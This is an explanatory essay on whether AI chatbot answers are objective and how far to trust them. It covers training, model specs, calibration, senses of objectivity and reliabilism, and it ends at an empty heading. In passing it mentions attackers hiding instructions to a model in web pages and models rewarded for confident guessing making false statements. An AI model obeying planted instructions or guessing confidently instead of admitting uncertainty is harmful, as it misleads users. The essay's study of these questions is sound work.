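# Whether AI answers are objective, and how far to trust them

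## How AI systems produce answers, and what it means to trust them to the right degree

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to answer questions. People use chatbots to look things up, get advice and settle arguments. Some treat the answers as statements of fact, while others see them as a summary of what people have written or as the outlook of the company that built the system. How far to trust an answer depends partly on which view is right and partly on the question.

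Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the boiling point of ethanol is, whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and whether abortion should be legal. The chatbot will answer each question in a fluent paragraph, in much the same tone.

Ethanol's boiling point, about 78 °C at normal atmospheric pressure, is a settled fact, meaning that competent people agree on the answer and on how to check it. The minimum wage question also has a factual answer, since a given rise in a given place either costs jobs or does not. But this fact is disputed, because nobody can observe the same town with and without the rise, and economists' estimates vary with the places they compare and the size of the increase. The abortion question is value-laden, which means that the answer depends partly on what one holds to be good, fair or important, in this case on one's views about the moral status of the fetus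 and a woman's claim to decide about her own body. Data can inform the question, for example by showing how bans affect maternal deaths, but two people who agree on every figure may still vote differently.

An answer can go wrong before it makes any claim if it treats the question as the wrong kind, and a small change of wording can change what kind of question it is. Whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs is a disputed question of fact, but whether the government should raise it depends partly on values. People often answer the first question as if they were answering the second. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that a trustworthy system has to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which they note current models often mix up. They also argue that it should recognise a firm scientific consensus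 even when a loud fringe disputes it.

### How an answer is made

Developers first train a model to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9, and 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty a little smaller. After training on an enormous amount of text, the parameters hold a great deal of information about the world, which Marchal and colleagues call parametric knowledge.

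At this stage, the content comes from the people who wrote the text and the company staff who chose which text to use. No step in the procedure checks whether a claim is true. This hardly matters for ethanol, because the reference works agree and nearly all the probability goes to one number. But economists disagree about minimum wages in the text, so the probability is split among several continuations. A chatbot usually picks its words at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days.

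All the training after text prediction is called post-training. In human-feedback training, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the company then adjusts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. What counts as a good answer therefore depends on the raters and on whoever wrote the guidelines they follow. A rater can look up the boiling point of ethanol in seconds, but few could check an employment estimate, even though all of them can tell whether the paragraph around it reads as clear and fair. We need evidence to know how far their preferences favour truth.

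Training on checkable tasks replaces the rater's preference with an external test. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its test suite. A model could be trained on boiling points this way, with a table of measured values as the test. No such table exists for the net effect of the next minimum wage rise, and still less for the abortion question. Developers have partly worked around this by having a model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, in subjects where no automatic check exists, as Marchal and colleagues describe. The rubric's author then sets the standard, so this method is closer to training on human feedback than to using a proof checker.

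Leading AI developers around the world have also begun to publish documents describing how they want their models to behave (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks instructions from the company, from developers who build products on the model, and from users. Developers and users cannot override the hard safety rules, but they can change the defaults. The model can adapt its tone to the context, but it should depart from its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. A developer can therefore tell the model to write from a particular point of view, within the safety rules, and users of that developer's product may get answers with a slant that ChatGPT itself would not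 show. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith ask for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, and for several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Under that rule, Claude should give more than one perspective on both the minimum wage question, where the evidence is unsettled, and the abortion question, where people's values differ.

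Written instructions shape an AI system's answers in two ways. Companies can use them in training, as Anthropic does with its constitution at various stages, including by having Claude produce some of the training data from it. The company or a developer can also put instructions in a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation. Neither method is exact. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match its Model Spec, because training can lag behind the document or teach something nobody intended. A published instruction is therefore good evidence of what the maker wanted, but weaker evidence of what a given answer contains.

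Two more sources add content when a user asks a question. With web search, the system sends a query to a search engine, retrieves pages and gives their text to the model, which can draw on it when writing the answer. The claims come from the people who wrote the pages, and the search engine's ranking determines whose claims the model receives. For the minimum wage question, it might receive a briefing from a trade union or from a restaurant lobby. How models weigh conflicting pages remains largely opaque, according to Marchal and colleagues, who also warn that attackers can hide instructions to the model inside a web page.

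Memory gives the model stored facts about the user, earlier conversations and standing preferences. OpenAI treats memory and custom instructions as parts of the product outside the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the October revision of the Model Spec added guidance on their use, saying that conversations and memories should help the model understand what a person intends and prefers. A stored preference for Fahrenheit harmlessly changes the ethanol answer to about 173 °F. But a note that the user owns a restaurant could change which studies of the minimum wage come first, and the user would have no easy way to notice.

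*A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI answer as the joint result of nearly all these things, from the training text to the user's wording. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it fits how the systems work. It also explains why no single label, such as "fact", "opinion" or "policy", fits every answer. On ethanol, everything that contributes to the answer favors the same number, while on abortion the raters' tastes and the company's instructions can affect the answer far more.

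### Reliance and trust

People mean different things when they say they trust a thermometer and when they say they trust a doctor. Reliance means acting on a source because you expect it to perform, without holding it answerable. People rely on a thermometer in this way, and throw it away if it is wrong. Trust in the fuller sense requires someone who can be held answerable and blamed for letting you down, as a patient can blame a doctor who lied.

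Lee and See's much-cited 2004 paper on trust in machines, *Trust in automation*, draws on research into autopilots, factory controllers and similar equipment. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", a definition that covers both machines and people. The paper treats reliance as the behaviour that may follow from trust. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it, for instance, because there is no time to switch it on. Among the older definitions the paper collects, two by the sociologist Bernard Barber capture the difference between trusting a thermometer and trusting a doctor. The first is an expectation of technically competent performance, and the second is an expectation that people will honour a moral obligation to put others' interests above their own.

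A chatbot can meet Barber's first expectation. It is hard to see how it could meet the second, since, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an AI system suffers no real consequences when its judgement proves wrong. People do, and they choose their words partly with that in mind. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once listeners find them wrong, while hedging protects a speaker's reputation. A listener can therefore take a person's "I am sure" as some evidence that the person is right. A chatbot has no reputation to protect in this way, so the same words from it deserve weight only if its confident answers turn out right more often than its hesitant ones.

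The company behind the chatbot can be answerable, since customers can leave it and courts can fine it. People can also hold it to its promises. OpenAI, for example, commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. People can therefore trust the company in the fuller sense, but that is trust in its conduct. A company can keep every promise while its chatbot gets the research on the minimum wage wrong, so what most people call trusting a chatbot is, for any single answer, reliance.

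People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See call the first error misuse, which results from overtrust, and the second disuse, which results from distrust. The remedy is to match trust to how well the machine performs each function, because a person who holds one level of trust for a whole system will be wrong about some of its parts. With a chatbot, that means trusting its answers about ethanol and the minimum wage to different degrees. Askell and Carlsmith accept much the same standard for Claude. They write that depending on a source one cannot check is healthy when the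 source is reliable and the trust responds to its reliability.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. The confidence can be a user's in a chatbot or a chatbot's in its own answers. Ulmer and colleagues define a model as calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.45 are right 45% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level.

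The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *N*) × |accuracyᵍ − confidenceᵍ|

Here *n*ᵍ is the number of answers in group *g*, and *N* is the number of answers overall. Zero is a perfect score. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gives a confidence with each:

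| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.90 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight percentage points. The chatbot is somewhat overconfident in both groups.

Another chatbot could also get 70 of the 100 questions right but attach a confidence of 0.70 to every answer. All its answers would fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy, so its expected calibration error would be zero, which is better than the first chatbot's. Yet its confidence scores wouldn't help a user find the 30 wrong answers, because every answer has the same score.

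The second chatbot lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination can be measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The second chatbot scores 0.50, the same as a coin toss. The first scores about 0.64, if all answers within a group have the same confidence. A user with time to check 40 answers would find 18 of the first chatbot's 30 errors by checking its low-confidence group. With the second chatbot, the user would have to pick 40 answers at random and would find 12 errors on average.

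Good calibration on average can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose half of the second chatbot's questions were about chemistry, with all 50 right, and half were about labour economics, with 20 right. A confidence of 0.70 is too low for the chemistry and much too high for the economics, but the expected calibration error is still zero. Calibration can't be calculated for the value-laden question, because accuracy requires an agreed way of marking answers right or wrong, and there isn't one for whether abortion should be legal.

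Real chatbots have often failed on both counts. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases the models' confident and hedging words tracked correctness perfectly, and in others the models used more confident wording for wrong answers. The paper also cites a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Newer models may do better, so these numbers are a poor guide to current chatbots. The ambiguity of hedging words is a more lasting problem. In the studies of human language that the paper reviews, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

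### Three views of what an answer is

Lee and See say that trust in a machine can rest on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). They report that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. The disagreement about AI answers is over roughly the same three things.

On the reporting view, AI answers state facts and deserve trust in proportion to their track record. Marchal and colleagues support this view with reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to truth. Under that theory, a system does not need to understand the truth as long as its outputs are reliably true.

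On the aggregation view, AI answers summarise what many people have written and preferred. Zhao and colleagues call this "collective empiricism". They expect it to work well on mature problems, where people have tried, corrected and written down the answer many times, and to work badly on frontier or controversial ones.

The standpoint view holds that every AI answer reflects particular choices, above all those of the AI's makers. Even an instruction to be balanced is such a choice. An essay in Lawfare describes Anthropic's version of that instruction as a form of political liberalism in the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, who sought principles that citizens with different worldviews could all accept. The essay questions how well this approach suits users who put family or community before individual autonomy.

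## What objectivity could mean for an AI system

Some people who ask whether a chatbot is objective may want to know whether its answers are accurate, while others may want to know whether it takes sides. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison likened objectivity to an "improvised contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts". The journalist Vauhini Vara used the line in an article on OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025).

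The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004) that all uses of "objective" share the message "I endorse this and you should too". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses the word this way, saying that people can learn with ChatGPT only if they "trust ChatGPT to be objective". An endorsement is worth little unless people know the grounds for it, so Douglas asks what a person could check before giving one. She finds eight senses of objectivity, all of them matters of degree, and sorts them into three modes, covering people's dealings with the world, an individual's reasoning, and social processes.

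### Eight senses of objectivity

A result has manipulable objectivity if people can reliably use it as a tool, including in new settings. Douglas borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who says scientists stop doubting electrons once they can use them to make pictures of other things. Computer code is the clearest AI example. If a chatbot writes a function for sorting dates, and a programmer builds it into five programs that all keep working, she has good grounds to rely on it. The chatbot's explanation of the code could still be wrong. Similarly, Douglas notes that biologists can reliably manipulate a receptor in a cell without fully understanding what it does.

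Convergent objectivity means that several independent routes lead to the same result, as when a birdwatcher identifies a bird by both its colouring and its song. If a chatbot says that ethanol boils at 78 °C, its answer has convergent objectivity if a thermometer in the boiling liquid shows the same number. Agreement with a chemistry handbook is weaker support, because the model may have learned the number from handbooks. Asking for the answer in Fahrenheit as well adds no support. Douglas points out that the two scales agree because of a conversion rule, so their agreement isn't evidence that the thermometer works.

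*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) bases an account of truth for AI on a close relative of this sense. It starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or measuring method. Text prediction instead rewards probability. If the training text repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, Berlin would become the likely answer. The claim would still fail a comparison with newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias that had not copied one another.

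The main weakness of this account is that someone has to decide which changes are "admissible", meaning which changes should leave a fact unchanged. Nozick thought the answer emerges as science progresses. Douglas objects that this may amount to scientists telling us what is objective. Lopez-Paz concedes that there is so far only limited evidence that a training method based on this account outperforms ordinary training.

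Detached objectivity concerns an individual's reasoning. It forbids using values in place of evidence, so wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. A restaurant owner who hopes to hear that minimum wage rises reduce employment may find this standard hard to meet. If a chatbot gives him the same summary of the research as it gives a union organiser, its answer is detached from at least those two users' wishes. A chatbot has no business at stake, but it can still fail to be detached if its training rewarded it for pleasing people.

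Value-free objectivity is much stricter and allows no values in the reasoning. *Ontologies in Design* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot tended to present its responses this way, as uninfluenced by "personal beliefs or opinions", while Google's Bard wrote that its training data inevitably gave it a stance. Neither statement is good evidence of whether the chatbot was value-free, because a chatbot's description of itself is also a product of its training. Douglas would drop this sense of the word entirely.

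Value-neutral objectivity means taking a balanced position across a range of values, as a good literature review does. OpenAI promises something close to this. *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT should be "objective by default" on contested political and cultural topics, and explains this as helping users explore several perspectives. An answer on abortion that sets out the main positions fairly would qualify. But Douglas thinks balance is a mistake when one end of the range is racist or sexist, so someone has to decide which values to include before balancing them.

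Procedural objectivity, one of the social senses, requires that a process give the same outcome whoever carries it out, as marking a multiple-choice test does. An exam board could partly achieve this by having a chatbot grade every essay against one rubric, with the randomness in its choice of words switched off. Douglas warns that such procedures remove individual judgement but not values, which become part of the rules. People still decide what makes an essay good when they write the rubric, and how good it must be when they set the pass mark.

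Concordant objectivity means that competent observers agree without consulting one another. A chatbot's explanation of distillation has it if twenty chemists separately mark it as correct. The chemists could still all miss the same error. Agreement among twenty chatbots would be weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, because they were trained on much of the same text.

Interactive objectivity requires people to argue out their disagreements. Douglas takes its conditions from the philosopher Helen Longino: recognised channels for criticism, shared standards, responsiveness to criticism and equal intellectual authority. An economist can tell a chatbot that it has overlooked a study, and it may revise its estimate. But the correction normally lasts only for that conversation, so the next user gets the old estimate. A chatbot that gives way to anyone who pushes hard enough isn't responsive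 to criticism either. An AI answer can pass on what people have settled by arguing, but a single answer can hardly have this kind of objectivity.

How far an answer can meet each sense depends largely on the question:

| Sense | Ethanol's boiling point | Whether a minimum wage rise costs jobs | Whether abortion should be legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | Yes, a distiller can use it | Weakly, since nobody can rerun the rise | No |
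| Convergent | Yes | Partly, since methods disagree | Only on factual points |
| Detached | Yes | Yes, with care over which studies count | Only on factual points |
| Value-free | Nearly | No | No |
| Value-neutral | Not needed | Yes, on what the estimates mean for policy | Yes, within a chosen range |
| Procedural | Yes, with fixed settings | Yes, with fixed settings | Yes, with fixed settings |
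| Concordant | Yes | Not at present | No |
| Interactive | Only through people's debates | Only through people's debates | Only through people's debates |

Procedural objectivity is the only sense that a company could secure for all three questions just by changing its settings, but a user learns very little from it about whether an answer is right. Douglas argues that none of the eight senses reduces to another. A reasoner can be perfectly detached and still misread a table. So a company can show that its chatbot is balanced between left and right without showing that the chatbot's employment figures are correct.

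### The view from nowhere and non-human knowers

Douglas leaves out the most ambitious sense of objectivity, knowledge that is independent of all human thought, because nobody has a way to check for it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the ideal behind it the "view from nowhere". In a passage that Lopez-Paz quotes, Nagel says we move toward it by stepping back from our first view of something, forming a new view that includes the old one and its relation to the world, and then repeating the process. For example, the sun seems to cross the sky, and the later picture of a turning Earth explains why it seems to. An understanding is more objective the less it depends on the particular capacities of whoever has it.

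Critics reply that nobody ever achieves a view free of any particular standpoint. The feminist philosophers Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway add that claiming such a view hides the speaker's own standpoint. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) applies their ideas to language models.

Douglas suggests in passing a possible test, meeting some non-human knowers and comparing their findings with ours. A chatbot might seem to be a candidate. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) points out that a language model has no inherited wealth, citizenship or childhood, and loses nothing when taxes rise. He suggests that it may offer a "view from everywhere" by combining many human standpoints instead of setting them aside. He offers this as a hypothesis about moral judgement, and stresses that the model depends heavily on human text and on its makers.

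Because of that dependence on people, a chatbot can't be used for Douglas's test. If it agrees with us that ethanol boils at 78 °C, this is because we wrote the number down, so its agreement doesn't independently confirm the number. Similarly, a teacher can't find out whether her lecture was true by checking it against a student's notes, only whether the student was listening.

Douglas also considers whether a finding that surprised every human being would show independence. She doubts it, because people who had all deceived themselves could be surprised too, and she can think of no finding that surprised everyone. Surprise is even weaker evidence with chatbots, because an invented court case is also surprising. A system that learned from instruments, or from proofs that a program checks, would be a better candidate for independence because it could find answers nobody had written down, although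 people would still have chosen the instruments and the axioms.

### Mechanical objectivity

Much of the appeal of AI answers comes from an older hope of keeping human judgement out of the result, which Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity. In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, Galison traces this ideal through scientific atlases, the collections of reference images from which scientists learned to recognise skulls, crystals or clouds. In the 18th century, naturalists corrected their drawings toward an ideal specimen. From about the 1830s, scientists began to take pride in images made with as little intervention as possible. They printed lopsided snowflakes and even left in the yellow fringe at the edge of a microscope image, though they knew it came from the lens.

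This stopped people from drawing what their theories led them to expect, but medical students learned less from a blurred black-and-white photograph of a dissected body than from an artist's colour drawing. From the 1930s scientists again relied on judgement, now treated as a skill that people could learn, because trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately than they could by following any rule.

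Galison uses the word "algorists" for people who distrust human judgement so deeply that they see it as a breach of objectivity. A 1996 review that he describes supports their distrust. The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl examined 136 studies of prediction, on matters such as reoffending and medical outcomes, and in 128 of them formulas did at least as well as experts' informal judgement. Galison objects that mechanical objectivity is one virtue among several and can conflict with the others. For instance, a defendant can't properly challenge a sentencing algorithm that its maker keeps secret. The studies also concerned predictions that could later be checked against what happened, so they are a good reason to let a formula forecast reoffending but have no bearing on whether abortion should be legal.

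Douglas treats mechanical objectivity as a mixture of procedural, detached and convergent objectivity. Chatbots fit this concept only partly. A chatbot can look like the 19th-century camera because nobody intervenes while it computes an answer. But training has already built human judgement into the chatbot, and in that respect it has more in common with the trained observers who came after the camera.

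### Why learning from data involves values

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 40% of respondents believed that computer programs can make decisions free of human bias. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson cites this figure and argues that even a superhuman engineer with no interests of her own could not build a value-free program for real-world use. Johnson is criticizing the value-free ideal, which allows values that promote truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, to guide an inference but rules out social, ethical and political ones.

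Johnson starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of evidence fits more than one conclusion. Suppose employment in a town falls by 2% after a minimum wage rise. The cause may be the wage rise, a factory closure, or chance. To choose between these explanations, an economist needs assumptions about which other towns make a fair comparison.

Machine learning needs assumptions too. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others at predicting unseen cases if every possible world counts equally. A method works well only where its assumptions fit the world it is used in.

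Andrews uses the term "theory-free ideal" for the belief that data are enough without human concepts, and argues against it with two cases. One is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeded with a great deal of biology built in. Its designers gave it data on how related proteins had evolved, and the formula that scored its errors in training included terms for the geometry of chemical bonds. They could tell it worked because its predictions came close to structures that experimenters had already determined.

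Researchers who study gene activity reduce data with hundreds of thousands of dimensions to two-dimensional plots. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried this technique on a shape they already knew, the plot obscured the shape and showed groupings that did not exist, even though supporters recommend the technique as free of human bias. Human assumptions, by contrast, made AlphaFold more reliable, so human choices in an AI system are not in themselves a reason to distrust its answers.

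An assumption about chemical bonds is not a political value, so Johnson first argues, following Longino, that no clean line separates truth-seeking values from other values. For example, the sleeping pill Ambien came onto the US market in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Two decades later, research showed that women were getting nearly twice what they should. A single dose was simpler, but choosing simplicity meant treating the male body as the standard. A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that this was just bad science that better data corrected. That seems true of the dose, but it doesn't explain why it took twenty years to get that data.

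Johnson's argument from inductive risk is harder to answer. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Evidence never makes such a conclusion certain, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson imagines a program that recognises human shapes. Accuracy of 70% would be tolerable if the program switched on office lights, but a self-driving car would need it to be nearly perfect.

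The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the evidence gives a probability *p* that they are. The chatbot can say yes or send the user to a pharmacist. Let *c* be the cost of the trip to the pharmacist and *L* the cost of a wrong yes. Saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, so it is the better choice only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

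If a wrong yes is 1,000 times as bad as the trip, the chatbot should say yes only when *p* is above 0.999. For a question about when a film came out, where a wrong year is twice as bad as no answer, the threshold is 0.5. If *p* is 0.95 in both cases, the chatbot should give the year but not say yes about the medicines. Chemistry doesn't determine how much worse a wrong yes is than the trip, and someone who judges it 100 times as bad gets a threshold of 0.99.

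Developers can make this choice without noticing. A test that gives zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" treats *L* as equal to *c*, so the threshold is zero and guessing is always the better strategy. Lopez-Paz cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that rewarding confident guesses in this way is a root cause of the false statements models make up.

A choice between errors can also be a choice between groups of people. US judges use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Johnson explains that researchers then proved that a score can't be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have the same rates of false alarms and misses in each, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or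 the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

### Detachment without value-freedom

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A chatbot could likewise say that the medicines are 95% likely to be safe together and let the user weigh the danger. Richard Rudner, who set out the argument from inductive risk in 1953, had anticipated this reply. He held that reporting a probability already means accepting a claim about it, which may also be wrong. Johnson grants Jeffrey's point for the sake of argument but notes that most programs go on to classify and predict. Chatbots do too, since most of their answers are flat statements and few users would want a percentage on every sentence.

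A better defence gives up value-freedom but keeps detachment. In the medicine example, changing *L* moves the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 but leaves *p* at 0.95. Values help settle how much evidence is enough, but they don't change how strong the evidence is. Douglas similarly says that it is irrational to ignore evidence, but not to consider some errors worse than others.

Users can test a chatbot for detachment by describing the same study to it twice, changing only which political party the result helps, and seeing whether its assessment of the methods changes. If it does, someone's preference has probably replaced evidence. Values and evidence are harder to separate in practice, because values also affect which data people collect, and so affect *p*. But more data can expose a lopsided sample, while it can't show that *L* should be 1,000.

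### Objectivity as protection against our own failings

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks that the many senses of objectivity do have a common core. In *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, Koskinen (2018) argues that to call something objective is to say that we rely on it, and that others should too, because someone has averted important risks of error "arising from our imperfections as epistemic agents", meaning our failings as knowers. In *Objectivity in contexts*, Koskinen (2020) softens "averted" to "mitigated or averted". On this account, each of Douglas's senses identifies such a risk or a safeguard against one. For example, detachment guards against wishful thinking, and fixed procedures guard against individual whim.

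The account doesn't specify which risks are important, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about what is objective. It doesn't treat simple ignorance as a lack of objectivity, so a researcher who misses some data but considers it as soon as someone points it out has not shown a lack of objectivity. By that standard, a chatbot unaware of last month's minimum wage study is out of date but not biased.

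An AI system avoids several failings of individual people. It doesn't get tired or bored, it has no job or reputation at stake, and it can draw on far more text than anyone could read. It is much less able to avoid failings that people share. Koskinen points out that methods for screening out one researcher's bias don't work against the bias of a whole research community. A model that learns from a community's writing can pick up its shared bias, so if most textbooks treat the male body as the standard, the model probably will too. It can also spread the error further, because doctors make different mistakes and colleagues catch some of them, while one chatbot may give a million users the same wrong answer.

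Machines also have failings of their own. Lopez-Paz describes an image classifier whose training photographs mostly showed cows on grass and camels on sand. It learned to go by the colour of the ground and memorised the exceptions, so it got every new picture of a cow on a beach wrong. A person who knew what a cow was would not make that mistake. Machines can also be opaque. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) that many AI applications compute in ways too fast and complex for anyone to grasp fully, so scientists who use them depend on something they can't trust in the way they trust a colleague.

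Her definition of objectivity concerns the failings of human knowers, but the classifier's mistake is arguably more like a flaw in a lens. She accepts that something unrelated to objectivity can distort a result. A chatbot could therefore be objective in the sense of being free of personal whims and interests, and still make errors that no person would think to look for. Only its record on questions with known answers can show how often it makes such errors.

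## The view that AI answers report facts

Defenders of the reporting view hold that a chatbot's answers can give people good reason to believe something, just as a thermometer's readings can. A thermometer has no beliefs and understands nothing about heat, but a parent who reads 39 °C on one has good reason to think that a child has a fever, even if the parent doesn't know how the thermometer works. These defenders draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979.

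### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

An engineer can explain a thermometer completely, but nobody can follow all of the billions of calculations a chatbot performs to choose each token. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) address the same problem for scientific computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definitions, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every element of it that matters for justifying the result, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for her to know them all.

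Durán and Formanek explain opacity as a failure to access and survey a program's steps, where surveying means checking them all in a finite time. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could do both for a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do both for a large simulation. The computer scientist Julian Newman blamed opacity on poor software engineering. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates it, by hiding the details of one part of a program from people who work on another. Their reply is even stronger for language models, because training sets the parameters instead of an engineer writing them.

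Scientists could justifiably believe hardly any result from a large simulation if they first had to check every step. Durán and Formanek therefore propose computational reliabilism, the view that people can justifiably believe a computed result if they have used reliable methods to show that the process behind it is reliable. They list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

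All four have rough equivalents for a chatbot that answers questions about boiling points. Verification, which means checking that a program correctly carries out the intended calculation, is of little use here because no one wrote down a calculation for the chatbot. Validation means comparing results with the world. A chemist could ask for the boiling points of 500 liquids and check the answers against measured values. To test robustness, she could reword the questions and see whether the numbers change. She could also look at how earlier versions did, and use her own knowledge to spot an absurd number. If the chatbot does well, she can be justified in believing its answer about the next liquid, even though nobody can trace how it arrived at the number.

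Some philosophers think an AI system's success can show that it represents the world accurately, not only that it is reliable. A standard argument in the philosophy of science holds that the success of scientific predictions would be a miracle if the theories behind them weren't at least roughly true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) extends this argument to systems such as AlphaFold 2, arguing that accurate representation of parts of the world best explains their success. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gives the boiling point of ethanol, because the presence of the number in its training text could explain the answer.

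### Deferring to a system that outperforms you

A reliable source doesn't deserve deference from someone more reliable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a definition of authority that takes this into account. An epistemic authority is someone you correctly recognise as being in a substantially better position than you, in a particular subject and at a particular time, and as able and prepared to help you reach your goal, such as a true belief. A chatbot could therefore be an authority on tax law for most people but not for a tax lawyer.

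Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements, which would probably exclude chatbots. Rico Hauswald, whose work Lange builds on, requires only that an authority be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange rejects the definitions that require belief because he finds it very intuitive that some AI systems already act as authorities. That intuition doesn't justify rejecting them, since people may be wrong to treat these systems as authorities. The argument from track records is better because it doesn't depend on how authority is defined.

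Suppose an AI system correctly sorts 95% of skin marks into harmless and dangerous, a doctor sorts 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases:

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23

The system is right in about 83% (0.19/0.23) of these disagreements. If the doctor always follows it, she is right 95% of the time. If she overrules it in a randomly chosen quarter of their disagreements, her accuracy falls to about 91%. She can beat 95% only if she can tell in which disagreements the system is wrong.

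Lange thinks people should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system in four situations: the question lies outside the area in which the system was validated; there is evidence of bias or recurring errors; an equally reliable authority disagrees; or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. A doctor may know, for example, that a mark on a patient's skin is a burn from last week. Some philosophers think an authority's output should replace a user's own reasons, but Lange thinks it should count alongside them.

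Lange expects few current systems to qualify easily as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its area, ongoing checks of that accuracy, and a way for users to tell when they should stop deferring to it. Medical imaging systems come closest, because they do one well-defined job and some go through rigorous clinical trials. A general chatbot accepts questions on any subject, including subjects on which it hasn't been tested.

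### What kind of source a chatbot is

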